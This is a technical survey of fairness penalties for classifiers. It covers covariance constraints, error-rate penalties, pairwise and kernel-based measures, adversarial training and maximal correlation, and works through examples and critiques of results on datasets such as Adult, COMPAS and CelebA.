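covariance = (1/N) × sum over people of (sᵢ − average s) × dᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on the person's group, N is the number of people, and dᵢ is the linear score, which Zafar and colleagues describe as the signed distance from the decision boundary. If a share q of the people have s = 1, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the gap between the two groups' average linear scores. The linear score is actually the signed distance multiplied by the overall size of the coefficients, so doubling every coefficient and the intercept doubles the covariance without changing any decision.

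The covariance is convex because the linear score is linear in the coefficients, and a weighted sum of linear functions is linear, and therefore convex, whatever the signs of the weights. Zafar and colleagues say that the covariance is convex because the distance is convex in the coefficients, but that isn't enough, since some of the weights are negative. With equal numbers of men and women, the factor (sᵢ − average s) is +0.5 for one sex and −0.5 for the other, and multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave.

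They offered two ways to use the measure:

1. Minimise the log loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, where the user chooses c.
2. Minimise the absolute covariance while keeping the loss within a factor of 1 + γ of what an unconstrained model achieves.

The second version is meant for the "business necessity" defence in US law, which lets an employer justify some disparate impact (neutral-looking decisions that harm one group more than another) if that impact is the least possible for the performance required. The user can also set loss limits for individuals, for example to stop the fair model from rejecting people whom the unconstrained model accepted.

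The limit on covariance can also be written as a penalty, η times the absolute covariance. For a convex problem like this one, each limit c has a matching η that gives the same solution. A user who sets c knows how large the covariance can get but not how much accuracy will drop, while a user who sets η chooses how heavily to weigh covariance against accuracy without knowing the final covariance. The equivalence can fail for neural networks, whose objectives aren't convex.

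Zafar and colleagues tested the method on 45,222 records from Adult and on 41,188 clients of a bank, where the task was to predict who would subscribe to a term deposit. The sensitive attribute in the bank data was whether a client was aged 25 to 60. In the labels, 10% of clients in that age range subscribed, compared with 34% of younger and older clients, so the ratio of the two rates was 30%. The corresponding ratio for women and men in Adult was 36%. On both datasets, lowering the covariance raised the ratio in the classifier's predictions, and a covariance of zero coincided with equal rates on the training data. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had only observed this relationship, and other researchers later proved that it can fail.

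The covariance method was nearly tied with Kamishima's prejudice remover in accuracy at a given ratio, slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on the bank data. Zafar and colleagues objected that Kamishima's method uses the sensitive attribute when it makes a decision, which can amount to disparate treatment, the US legal term for decisions that use a protected trait. Their method needs the attribute only during training, so a near tie is a good result for it. But they left two-naive-Bayes out of the comparison, although it had clearly outperformed the prejudice remover on Adult.

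The gap also closed differently on the two datasets. On Adult, the fair classifiers gave fewer men and more women a positive prediction. On the bank data, they only took positive predictions away from younger and older clients, which is of little use to a bank looking for customers. Limits on individual losses prevented this by adding people from both groups to the positive class, but accuracy was lower for the same ratio.

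The method can handle several attributes at once, with a separate covariance limit for each. When Zafar and colleagues did this for race on Adult, the rates became nearly equal except for the category "Other", which had only 353 people.

### Unequal error rates

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, a companion paper by Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), addressed differences in error rates, which they called disparate mistreatment, for cases where the labels can be trusted. They kept the covariance but counted only misclassified people, setting the linear score to zero for everyone else.

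This replacement puts a kink in the function, so it is no longer linear. The signs of the weights now matter, because they make one group's terms convex and the other's concave. Heuristics for convex-concave programs can still solve the problem approximately, but Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that these don't guarantee the best solution.

*Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) restored convexity by selecting people by their true labels rather than by the model's mistakes. For false positives, Bechavod and Ligett take everyone whose true label is negative and penalise the gap between the two groups' average linear scores. For false negatives, they do the same with everyone whose true label is positive. The model's coefficients don't affect who is included, so each gap is linear in those coefficients, and its absolute value or square is convex.

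Both papers used COMPAS, which has records of 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. An ordinary logistic regression wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of the black defendants who didn't reoffend, against 17% of the white ones. It missed 31% of the black defendants who did reoffend and 61% of the white ones. The table gives results for methods designed to equalise both error rates between the two groups, with the gaps in percentage points.

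| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66.8% | 18 | 30 |
| Covariance over errors (Zafar and colleagues) | 66.1% | 3 | 11 |
| Retraining with extra weight on one group's errors | 66.0% | 1 | 9 |
| Separate thresholds for each race | 64.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gap in linear scores (Bechavod and Ligett) | 66.1% | 2 | 3 |

The simple retraining method that Zafar and colleagues used as a baseline did about as well as their covariance method here, but much worse on some synthetic data. All the methods they compared could use race when making decisions, so the test didn't show how a model would perform without it.

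The result in the last row comes from training on 70% of the data instead of 50%. When Bechavod and Ligett also trained on half the data, the gaps were 1 and 5 points at an accuracy of 65.9%, still smaller than those of the covariance method. On Adult, their squared penalty cut the false negative gap from 39 points to 9, while accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.3%. That drop erased about a third of the model's advantage over labelling everyone a low earner.

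Bechavod and Ligett also argued that correcting a finished classifier can be much worse than penalising it during training. In their example, the sensitive attribute matches the true label 90% of the time and another feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses only the sensitive attribute. Equalising its error rates afterwards leaves it no better than random guessing, while training with the penalty produces a classifier that uses the other feature and is right 80% of the time.

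This holds only if the person making the correction sees just the yes-or-no decisions. The best probability estimates use both features. In the group with the attribute, they are 0.97 for people who have the other feature and 0.69 for those who don't. In the group without the attribute, they are 0.31 and 0.03. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second separate people by the other feature alone, which gives the same fair classifier as the penalty.

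### Comparing people in pairs

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, built a family of penalties out of cross pairs, each with one person from each group. For a pair i and j, let Δ be the difference between their linear scores, and let d be a weight that is larger when their true outcomes are closer. With yes-or-no labels, d is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the penalties are

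individual = (1/(n₁n₂)) × sum of d × Δ²

group = [(1/(n₁n₂)) × sum of d × Δ]²

hybrid = [average Δ among pairs with positive labels]² + [average Δ among pairs with negative labels]²

All three penalties are convex because Δ is linear in the coefficients. They differ in whether one pair's difference can cancel another's. Suppose a man and a woman who would both repay a loan have linear scores of 3 and 1, and a man and a woman who would not repay have scores of −2 and 0. The man's score is 2 points higher than the woman's in the first pair and 2 points lower in the second. The group penalty is zero because these differences cancel. The hybrid penalty is 2² + (−2)² = 8, and the individual penalty is (4 + 4)/4 = 2.

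Score differences can also cancel out among people with the same label. If two men who repay have scores of 3 and 1, and two women who repay both have scores of 2, the group and hybrid penalties are zero but the individual penalty is 1.

With yes-or-no labels, the hybrid penalty equals the sum of Bechavod and Ligett's two squared penalties, because the average difference over all cross pairs is the difference between the two groups' averages. For people with the same label, the individual penalty averages Δ², which equals the squared gap between the group averages plus the variance of the scores within each group. The penalty therefore stays above zero even when men and women have identical spreads of scores, unless everyone with the same label gets the same score. This helps explain why Berk and colleagues found that individual fairness reduced accuracy more than group fairness on most of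 their datasets.

All of these penalties, and the covariance, are zero for a model that gives everyone the same score. A low penalty can therefore mean either that a model is fair or that it gives everyone similar scores, and one can tell which only from the prediction loss. Berk and colleagues report that their models approached the best constant prediction as the penalty weight grew. The group penalty doesn't require this, because it rules out only one combination of coefficients and the model can still use the rest. A possible reason is that they chose a new L2 weight by cross-validation for each fairness weight, and the L2 weight also rose, which pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

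To compare the cost of fairness across datasets, they defined the price of fairness. If α is the fraction of the original unfairness that a user will tolerate, then

price(α) = lowest error with unfairness at most α times the original ÷ error of the unpenalised model

For example, if halving the penalty raises the squared error from 0.10 to 0.11, the price of fairness at α = 0.5 is 1.1. At α = 1 it is always 1. They plotted it for six datasets.

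| Dataset | Records | Smaller group | Sensitive attribute | What happened as α fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 10,771 | Sex | Individual fairness cost much less with one model for everyone than with one per sex |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 227 | Race | Price rose steadily |
| COMPAS | 3,373 | 1,455 | Race | Price rose only mildly |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 11,888 | Sex | Price rose a lot for group and hybrid fairness, less for individual |
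| Law school | 27,478 | 12,079 | Sex | Price rose steadily, and group fairness cost more with one model for everyone |
| Sentencing | 5,969 | 385 | Sex | Price rose only mildly |

The price of fairness is relative to each model's starting point, so a low price doesn't mean the final model is fairer than one with a high price. The Adult result is also odd, because two separate models can use the same coefficients as a single model and so should never do worse. Berk and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, since separate models have more coefficients in total and each model is fit on less data.

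Their experiments also show that a convex problem can still be hard to solve. The Adult dataset has about 235 million cross pairs. The solver became unstable when they used too many, so they sampled roughly two pairs for each member of the smaller group. They also used only 30–50% of the records in each of the larger datasets.

### Can a convex penalty use probabilities?

Goel, Yaghini and Faltings (2018), in *Non-Discriminatory Machine Learning through Convex Fairness Criteria*, objected that the covariance has no clear meaning in terms of probabilities. They proposed maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms of each person's probability of a positive decision, with a limit on how far the prediction loss may rise. The problem is convex because −ln p, unlike p, is a convex function of the coefficients. Each person's weight is the share of negative labels in their group divided by the group's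 size. On the Adult dataset, a woman's weight would be about 2.6 times a man's.

But −ln p is also the log loss for a person with a positive label, so the method amounts to adding a copy of every person to the training data, labelled positive, with larger weights for disadvantaged groups. The objective doesn't measure the gap between groups, and without the limit on the loss, the best solution would be to approve everyone. Goel and colleagues report that the method's trade-off between fairness and accuracy is competitive with that of the covariance method.

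*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also calculates its penalty from probabilities. It predicts which of 67,901 high-risk patients would develop end-stage kidney disease within the following year. It penalises gaps in true positive rates because missing a patient who needs treatment is the more harmful error. For each of three groups (Black, Asian and non-white Hispanic patients), the penalty takes the average predicted probability among white patients who developed the disease, subtracts the average among the group's patients who did, and multiplies the result by the group's size and a penalty weight.

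Nakamoto and colleagues describe their loss as convex, which is true in the predicted probabilities but not guaranteed in the coefficients that logistic regression fits. The penalty only adds and subtracts probabilities, so the loss stays convex in them, but an S-shaped curve converts the coefficients into those probabilities. A Black patient who developed the disease contributes −ln p − bp to the loss, where p is the predicted probability of disease and b is about 15 times the penalty weight. Once the weight exceeds about 0.066, this term is no longer convex in the coefficients when p is low. Nakamoto and colleagues searched a range of weights that includes this value.

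Nakamoto and colleagues avoid the problem in the model they fitted by converting the penalty into weights on the training data and running a weighted logistic regression, which is convex. With a penalty weight of 0.05 for all three groups, a Black patient who developed the disease counts about 1.8 times as much as usual, and a white patient who did counts about two thirds as much. This method is close to the Eindhoven group's reweighing. It minimises a different objective from the one Nakamoto and colleagues state, because they treat log loss and misclassification loss as interchangeable in the conversion.

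The results were good for two of the three groups. Without a penalty, the true positive rate was 6 points lower for Black patients than for white patients, 8 points lower for non-white Hispanic patients and 15 points lower for Asian patients. One set of penalty weights eliminated the gaps for Black and non-white Hispanic patients and cut the gap for Asian patients to 10 points. Only 104 Asian patients in the data developed the disease. The overall true positive rate rose slightly, from 38% to 39%. Accuracy stayed at 95%, but that means little when only 4% of the patients developed the disease. Other weights reduced the gap for Asian patients to 4 points or less, but the overall true positive rate then fell to between 27% and 32%.

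## Does a penalty of zero mean equal decisions?

A penalty computed from scores can be zero while the decisions differ widely between groups. Suppose a classifier gives all ten people in group A a score of 0.6. In group B, it gives six people 0.9 and four people 0.15. Both groups average 0.6, so the prejudice remover's penalty, which depends only on group averages, is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts everyone in group A and only six people in group B. Moving the threshold can remove this gap or reverse it.

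| Threshold | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 40 points in favour of A |
| 0.7 | 0 | 6 | 60 points in favour of B |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | None |

The penalty can also be positive when the decisions are equal. If everyone in group A scored 0.6 and everyone in group B scored 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 would accept them all, but the penalty would still be positive.

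### Model-based and actual independence

Kamishima's group analysed this problem while trying to explain why two-naive-Bayes, a much simpler method, had outperformed their own penalty. They distinguished two kinds of independence. Model-based independence means that decisions would be unrelated to the sensitive attribute if each were drawn at random using the model's probabilities. A person with a score of 0.6 would then have a 60% chance of acceptance, and each group in the example could expect six acceptances. Actual independence means that the decisions people get after the threshold is applied are unrelated to the attribute.

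The two can differ because of the threshold or because of model bias, the mismatch between the population as a model describes it and the real one. For instance, naive Bayes assumes a simplified population, and independence in that population may not hold for real applicants. The prejudice remover avoids model bias by averaging scores over real people in the training data, but the threshold can still make its decisions unequal. Two-naive-Bayes avoids both problems because its routine counts actual decisions each time it adjusts the model.

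An example from the paper shows how the threshold can cause a gap even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose 40% of each group have positive labels, and the model uses one yes-or-no feature besides group membership. In the protected group, 50% of the positives and 20% of the negatives have this feature. In the other group, the figures are 40% and 30%, so the feature is less informative. Protected people with the feature, who make up 32% of their group, have a 62.5% chance of a positive label, so the classifier accepts them. In the other group, the feature raises the chance to only 47%, so the classifier accepts nobody. With these figures for the feature, the two groups get equal decisions only if exactly half of each group have positive labels, or if positives are so rare or so common that everyone gets the same decision.

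Kamishima and colleagues therefore changed the prejudice remover to compute the mutual information from decisions. The new penalty is not differentiable because decisions jump at the threshold, so they had to replace the conjugate gradient solver with Powell's method. This method searches along one direction at a time and needs only the objective's value, not its slope.

They tested both versions on 15,696 records from Adult and 60,420 records from a Dutch census, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high-income occupation. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both datasets. Positive labels made up 23.5% of Adult and 47.6% of the Dutch data.

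| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Calders-Verwer score | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression without sex | 86.2% | 0.172 | 18.5% |
| Adult, original penalty | 81.4% | 0.056 | 5.0% |
| Adult, penalty on decisions | 82.8% | 0.008 | 24.1% |
| Adult, adjusted thresholds | 84.0% | 0.000 | 16.9% |
| Dutch, logistic regression without sex | 81.9% | 0.171 | 42.2% |
| Dutch, original penalty | 79.0% | 0.161 | 32.0% |
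| Dutch, penalty on decisions | 71.6% | 0.001 | 63.5% |
| Dutch, adjusted thresholds | 77.8% | −0.001 | 43.3% |

On Adult, the change improved both fairness and accuracy. As the 2012 results had suggested, the original penalty had narrowed the gap mainly by leading the classifier to label nearly everyone a low earner. The classifier identified only 21% of the high earners with the original penalty, compared with 65% with the new one. On the Dutch data, the original penalty barely changed the gap. The new one removed it, but accuracy was ten percentage points lower than with ordinary logistic regression.

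The solver probably caused much of that loss. The adjusted-threshold method trains a separate logistic regression for each group, then adds a constant to each group's scores so that both groups have the same acceptance rate. It tries many rates and keeps the one under which the training labels are most probable. The penalty method also has separate coefficients and intercepts for each group, so it could have produced the same classifier, which was six points more accurate. When Kamishima and colleagues also required the adjusted-threshold method to accept as many people as there were positive labels, it lost less than one point of accuracy on either dataset.

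Their naive Bayes results show most clearly the risk of relying on model-based independence. Imposing it on the Dutch data more than doubled the Calders-Verwer score, from 0.159 to 0.346. Imposing actual independence brought the score to −0.002, with an accuracy of 76.5% instead of 80.8%.

Equal decisions are not necessarily better, though. Kamishima and colleagues also generated synthetic datasets of 10,000 people in which they knew each person's fair label, trained classifiers on biased labels, and checked the predictions against the fair ones. Classifiers trained with the original penalty predicted 92.0% of the fair labels correctly, compared with 90.6% for the new penalty, although the new penalty left a smaller gap between the groups.

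### How convex penalties miss the gap

Convex penalties compare linear scores, which are even further from the decisions. In *Fairness-aware Classification*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018) constructed one case in which the gap in linear scores is zero but the acceptance rates differ by 25 percentage points, and another in which the rates are equal but the gap is 0.5. A test that requires a zero gap in linear scores would therefore pass the unfair classifier and fail the fair one.

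In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) examined in more detail four relaxations, which are easier versions of a fairness requirement. The first two, the covariance of Zafar and colleagues and a near-identical measure by Donini and colleagues, are linear. The third is the convex-concave measure from Zafar's second paper, and the fourth is a pair of bounds by Zhang and colleagues.

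Changing the intercept does not affect the linear relaxations. The covariance is a weighted sum of people's linear scores, and the weights add up to zero, so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. But adding that number is equivalent to moving the threshold, which can create a large gap or reverse one. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) had already derived the same constraint from acceptance rates and noted that the threshold drops out of the formula. Lohaus and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 600 synthetic data points by shifting the boundary of a classifier trained with the linear constraint, which changed the real gap but not the relaxed one.

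The problem is worse with flexible models. Linear scores have no upper limit, so a model can change a group's average by making a few scores extreme. In a group of ten, raising one accepted person's score from 2 to 12 raises the average by 1 without changing any decision. A kernel model, which scores people by their similarity to training examples, can single out individuals in this way more easily than a simple model can. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel models on 1,000 Adult records and found that, unless regularisation kept the models simple, tightening the fairness limit did not change the gap in decisions.

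They also used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The task was to predict from 38 other labels, such as "bald" or "eyeglasses", whether a person was smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages over ten runs for linear models, including those trained with SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues proposed.

| Method | Gap in linear scores | Gap in acceptance rates | Error |
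|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% |
| Covariance constraint | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% |

The covariance constraint removed 96% of the gap in scores but only four points of the gap in decisions. SearchFair nearly equalised the decisions but left most of the gap in scores. The covariance constraint did better with linear models on the Adult and Dutch data, where it left reasonably small gaps, but these grew when Lohaus and colleagues switched to a kernel.

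### Can bounds guarantee a small gap?

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the training problem convex while still controlling the real gap. Acceptance is a step function of the linear score f, equal to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. To limit the gap in one direction, they replaced the step with max(0, 1 + f), which is never below it. To limit the gap in the other direction, they used min(1, f), which is never above it. The resulting problem is convex, and they proved that suitable limits on these substitutes keep the real gap within a range the user chooses. On Adult and the Dutch data, their method reached much smaller gaps than either of Zafar's methods.

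Lohaus and colleagues found that the guarantee had little practical value. On their synthetic data, no classifier could meet the constraints if the user asked for a gap of at most 1.13 in both directions, even though a gap can't be larger than 1. This is because the upper substitute is always at least 1 above the lower one, which makes the guaranteed range at least as wide as the range between the most biased classifiers possible in each direction. Every classifier falls within that range anyway, which Zhang and colleagues calculated as −0.967 to 0.967 for the Adult dataset. Their guarantee therefore can't explain the small gaps in their experiments.

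The same calculation of the extremes is better used to check whether a fairness constraint is needed. If even the most biased classifier possible has a small gap, no constraint is necessary. Suppose 51 of 100 male applicants and 48 of 100 female applicants have high grades, and a college can decide only by whether an applicant's grades are high. The acceptance rates can't differ by more than three points under any rule.

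### Searching for the right penalty weight

SearchFair uses a relaxation only to steer the model and checks the real gap separately. It minimises

prediction loss + λ × relaxed gap + β × L2 term

where the relaxed gap keeps its sign. An absolute value would pull the model towards equality, but a signed gap keeps pushing as λ grows, and the model can end up favouring the other group. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the real gap changes continuously with λ. So if it is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere in between. The algorithm starts with λ at 0 and 1, trains a model at the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes, and repeats this ten times.

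The theorem is about the gap in the whole population, which practitioners have to estimate from the sample. It also assumes that almost nobody's score lies exactly on the threshold. If every feature is categorical, many people with identical features can cross the threshold together, and the gap may jump past zero.

The theorem also does not guarantee accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair and the competing methods came close to demographic parity only by giving nearly everyone the same label. Kamishima's adjusted thresholds had kept 84% accuracy on Adult with equal acceptance rates, but that method used sex to make decisions. Lohaus and colleagues removed sex from the inputs but also used fewer features, so it is hard to isolate how much removing sex reduced accuracy.

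Another objection is that SearchFair needs a value of λ at which the gap has changed sign, and Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) showed in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* that such a value may not exist. Their argument applies to surrogates that can grow without limit, such as the linear score. Suppose 4% of men and 1% of women have a certain job, and 0.5% of the whole population have that job and a high income. Once the job's coefficient is very negative, lowering it by another unit adds about 0.005 to the average log loss but takes 0.03 off the gap in linear scores. At any penalty weight above 0.005/0.03, or about 0.17, the solver can lower the total of loss and penalty without limit, whatever happens to the real gap.

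On Adult, the feature for protective-service jobs, which 4% of people have, causes this breakdown at a weight of only 0.066. With an L2 term, the coefficient stays finite but can still grow large enough to do damage. Lohaus and colleagues made the change of sign a condition of their guarantee, and if the sign doesn't change, users of their algorithm are supposed to try other limits or another relaxation. The objection therefore doesn't disprove the theorem, but it does narrow the cases in which the theorem helps.

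One unusual person can have a similar effect. Bendekgey and Sudderth created a synthetic dataset in which a linear penalty reduced the gap to 3 points with 74% accuracy. They then added a single point with feature values of 1,000, far outside the range of the others, which the unpenalised model classified correctly. Reaching the same gap with the linear penalty now reduced accuracy to 53%. One of their surrogates, a smooth upper bound called the log-sigmoid sum, still gave 74%. They advise users to raise the penalty weight while monitoring the real gap, because the surrogate may have to go well below zero before the decisions are fair enough.

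### Getting closer to the threshold

In *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020) give up convexity so that their penalty matches the decisions more closely. They replace each person's score with a narrow bell curve centred on it, and count the area above the threshold as that person's contribution to the acceptance rate. Someone just above the threshold counts as slightly more than half accepted, and someone far above it as fully accepted. The estimated rate changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can minimise the difference in estimated rates between groups.

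With a width of 0.1, the value they used in their experiment on made-up data, each person in group A from the first example counts as 84% accepted, because their score of 0.6 is one width above the threshold of 0.5. Group B's rate is almost exactly 60%. The penalty therefore measures a gap of 24 points. The average scores showed no gap, and the real one is 40 points. A width of 0.01 gives the correct 40 points, but the bell curves then barely reach the threshold, so small changes in the scores have almost no effect on the penalty. The solver has nearly the same problem with the raw decisions.

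Cho and colleagues say that the choice of width matters little. They base this on a test of three widths on 10,000 scores drawn from a bell curve centred on the threshold, which gave estimated acceptance rates of 50.6% to 50.9% against a true rate of 50%. But any width would give about half in this test, because the curve is symmetrical around the threshold.

Their results are more persuasive. On the made-up data, their method reduced the gap below a level that the covariance method could not get past. On COMPAS, with four groups defined by race and sex, their method had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity among the methods they compared. However, they used a small neural network for their own penalty and paired the covariance with a kernel model, the kind of combination that Lohaus and colleagues found unreliable. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth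 Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) continues the research on closer surrogates, imposing them as constraints.

### When scores matter more than decisions

The older penalties can make sense when a system doesn't apply a fixed threshold. If a college admits people by weighted lottery, for example, equal average probabilities mean equal expected admission rates. Equal average scores also mean equal average interest rates if a lender sets rates in proportion to scores. Kamishima and colleagues accept that model-based independence can be a valid fairness constraint, and object only that its assumptions don't match how people use classifiers.

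Thresholds can also change, as when a bank tightens its lending in a recession, and a classifier trained to give equal decisions at a threshold of 0.5 may give very unequal ones at 0.7. This is a good reason to care about scores, but it doesn't support a penalty on averages. Decisions are equal at every threshold only if the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and the groups in the first example have the same average but very different distributions.

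### When does a penalty change the best decision?

Even a penalty computed directly from decisions might not change them. In *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, Finocchiaro (2023) studied when such a penalty changes decisions, assuming a model flexible enough to make the best decision for every person. Property elicitation is the study of what a loss function leads a model to output. For example, minimising squared error leads it to output the expected outcome, while minimising the number of errors leads it to output the more likely one.

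Finocchiaro proved that, under mild conditions, a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged for every possible population only if it is constant or would, on its own, lead to the same decisions as the loss. Penalties on gaps in acceptance rates, false positive rates or true positive rates don't meet this condition, so each changes the best decisions in some populations.

Suppose a classifier decides on two loan applicants from different groups, and its training objective adds (1 − λ) times the average chance of error to λ times the gap in acceptance rates. If the first applicant has an 80% chance of repaying and the second has 40%, the most accurate choice is to approve only the first, with an average error of 0.3. Approving both raises the error to 0.4 but removes the gap, so it gives a lower objective once λ exceeds 1/11 (about 0.09). If the chances are 60% and 20%, the same λ leads to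 refusing both, including an applicant who would probably repay. The penalty is zero whether both are approved or both are refused, so the objective counts the two outcomes as equally fair.

Two other kinds of penalty do meet the condition. A calibration penalty measures how far predictions are from each person's true probability, and a bounded-group-loss penalty adds up the average loss in each group. Neither compares one group's decisions with another's. They can help when a model is too simple to fit everyone well, because they give errors in small groups more weight, but they would not change a perfectly accurate model.

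The theorem covers penalties on decisions. A penalty on scores can have even less effect, because it can change the scores without moving anyone across the threshold. The theorem also doesn't establish whether decisions change on a given dataset. In Finocchiaro's experiments on made-up data, 30% of one group had positive labels, and a demographic parity penalty made a significant difference only once the other group's share reached about 50%. On a German lending dataset, where the shares were 73% for people aged 25 or over and 58% for younger people, none of the penalties made a significant difference at any weight. Finocchiaro's partial explanation is that the average member of each group would get the loan with or without a penalty. But a penalty can still change the outcome for applicants near the threshold, even when both groups' averages are well above it.

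## What did stronger measures of dependence add?

Covariance detects only straight-line relationships, so a score can depend heavily on age and still have zero covariance with it. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from people aged 20, 40 and 60. Its model gives the 20- and 60-year-olds a score of 0.8 and the 40-year-olds a score of 0.2. The average age is 40, so the covariance between age and score is

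[(20 − 40) × 0.8 + (40 − 40) × 0.2 + (60 − 40) × 0.8] / 3 = 0

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender refuses every 40-year-old and approves everyone else. From 2015 on, researchers built penalties from measures that can detect such patterns. Some compare whole distributions of scores, so they also detect unequal decisions between groups with equal average scores.

### Comparing people with kernels

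A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−difference²/(2σ²)), is 1 when the values are identical and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. The user chooses the width σ, which determines how quickly the kernel falls.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses one kernel, K, for people's scores and another, L, for their sensitive attributes. It is high when people with similar attributes tend to have similar scores:

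HSIC = average of K × L over all pairs + (average K) × (average L) − 2 × average over people of (a person's average K × their average L)

If each kernel multiplied its two inputs, HSIC would be the squared covariance, which is zero for the lender. With Gaussian kernels of width 0.3 for scores and 20 for ages, HSIC is about 0.03, so a penalty on it would detect the pattern. Pérez-Suay and colleagues added such a penalty to kernel regression in 2017.

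Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the score distributions of two groups:

MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

In the earlier example of two groups with equal average scores, everyone in group A scores 0.6, while six people in group B score 0.9 and four score 0.15. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, the average similarity is 1 within group A, 0.52 within group B and 0.23 between the groups, so MMD² is about 1.07. This result depends heavily on the kernel width. At a width of 2, all the scores count as nearly identical, and MMD² drops to 0.0008.

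*Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences* (2015) used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to help estimate a broad family of divergences and to limit how much dependence could appear outside the training data. Flavien Prost and colleagues later based a penalty called MinDiff directly on MMD.

Decisions can be arbitrary even when two groups have identical score distributions. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, describe a model that sets salaries by predicting job candidates' skill. For candidates aged up to 40, skill matches college grades. For older candidates it matches work experience, which the model can't observe. The most accurate model predicts skill from grades for the younger group and gives every older candidate the same middling prediction. To equalise the distributions, the model has to spread out the older candidates'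 predictions. It does this using their grades, which have nothing to do with their skill, so their salaries are effectively random.

### Training against an adversary

In 2018 Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell proposed training a second model, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output. Training alternates between the adversary, which minimises its own loss, and the classifier, which minimises its prediction loss minus a multiple of the adversary's loss. If the adversary also receives the true label, the method can aim for equalised odds, because the output then helps the adversary only when it adds to the information about the attribute that the label already provides.

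Adversarial training is closely related to Kamishima's penalty. Suppose again that half the applicants are men and that a classifier approves 30% of the men and 10% of the women. With no information about an applicant, an adversary's best prediction is a 50% chance of each sex, which gives a log loss of 0.693. Given the decisions, its best prediction is a 75% chance that an approved applicant is a man and a 44% chance that a refused one is, which lowers the loss to 0.661. The reduction of 0.032 is the mutual information between decision and sex, so maximising a perfect adversary's loss is the same as minimising mutual information.

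An adversary that receives scores instead of decisions can use their whole distribution, which the prejudice remover does not use. But in practice the adversary's loss is higher than the best possible, so it underestimates the dependence, and the classifier can improve its objective by finding patterns that the adversary misses. Monnier and colleagues cite underestimation and unstable training as reasons to avoid such methods.

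### From correlation to maximal correlation

Alex Beutel and colleagues at Google used a simpler measure in 2019. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) classify both it and Zafar's covariance as Pearson correlation in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*. Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two variables' standard deviations. Unlike the covariance, it stays the same when every linear score doubles, so a model can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking its scores. But the correlation is still zero for the lender, and for any two groups with equal average scores.

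Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, turned to the maximal correlation:

maximal correlation = highest correlation between f(score) and g(attribute), over all functions f and g

For the lender, let g be the squared distance from age 40. It equals 400, 0 and 400 for the three ages, which matches the pattern of scores perfectly, so the maximal correlation is 1. The maximal correlation is zero only if the score and the attribute are independent.

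Nobody can search through all possible functions, so Mary and her or his colleagues' method penalises an upper bound. For discrete variables this is the chi-square divergence:

χ² = sum over all y and s of P(y, s)² / (P(y) × P(s)) − 1

The maximal correlation measures only the strongest pattern of dependence, while χ² adds up the squared strengths of all the patterns, so it can't be smaller than the squared maximal correlation. For continuous attributes, Mary and colleagues estimate the probabilities by smoothing the data with a kernel, so a developer can protect age or financial status without dividing people into bands. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) instead uses neural networks to search for f and g.

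How well the chi-square penalty does depends partly on how fairness is measured. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) compared it with another approximation, Soft-HGR, on the Communities and Crime data. Soft-HGR had no advantage when fairness was measured by maximal correlation, but had a modest one when it was measured by mutual information. In a second test, the researchers gave a trained model five more training steps with a fairness penalty, using only ten examples. Soft-HGR did better on both measures, while the chi-square version's prediction error was still far from returning to the model's original level.

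Lowy and colleagues use the same chi-square divergence under the name exponential Rényi mutual information. For the classifier that approves 30% of men and 10% of women, it is 0.0625. The ordinary correlation between decision and sex is 0.25, and its square is also 0.0625. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the measure equals the squared correlation, so it detects no dependence that correlation would miss.

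Like the prejudice remover, the penalty depends only on group averages, so it is zero for groups A and B above. Lowy and colleagues' main contribution was a better way to estimate the penalty during training.

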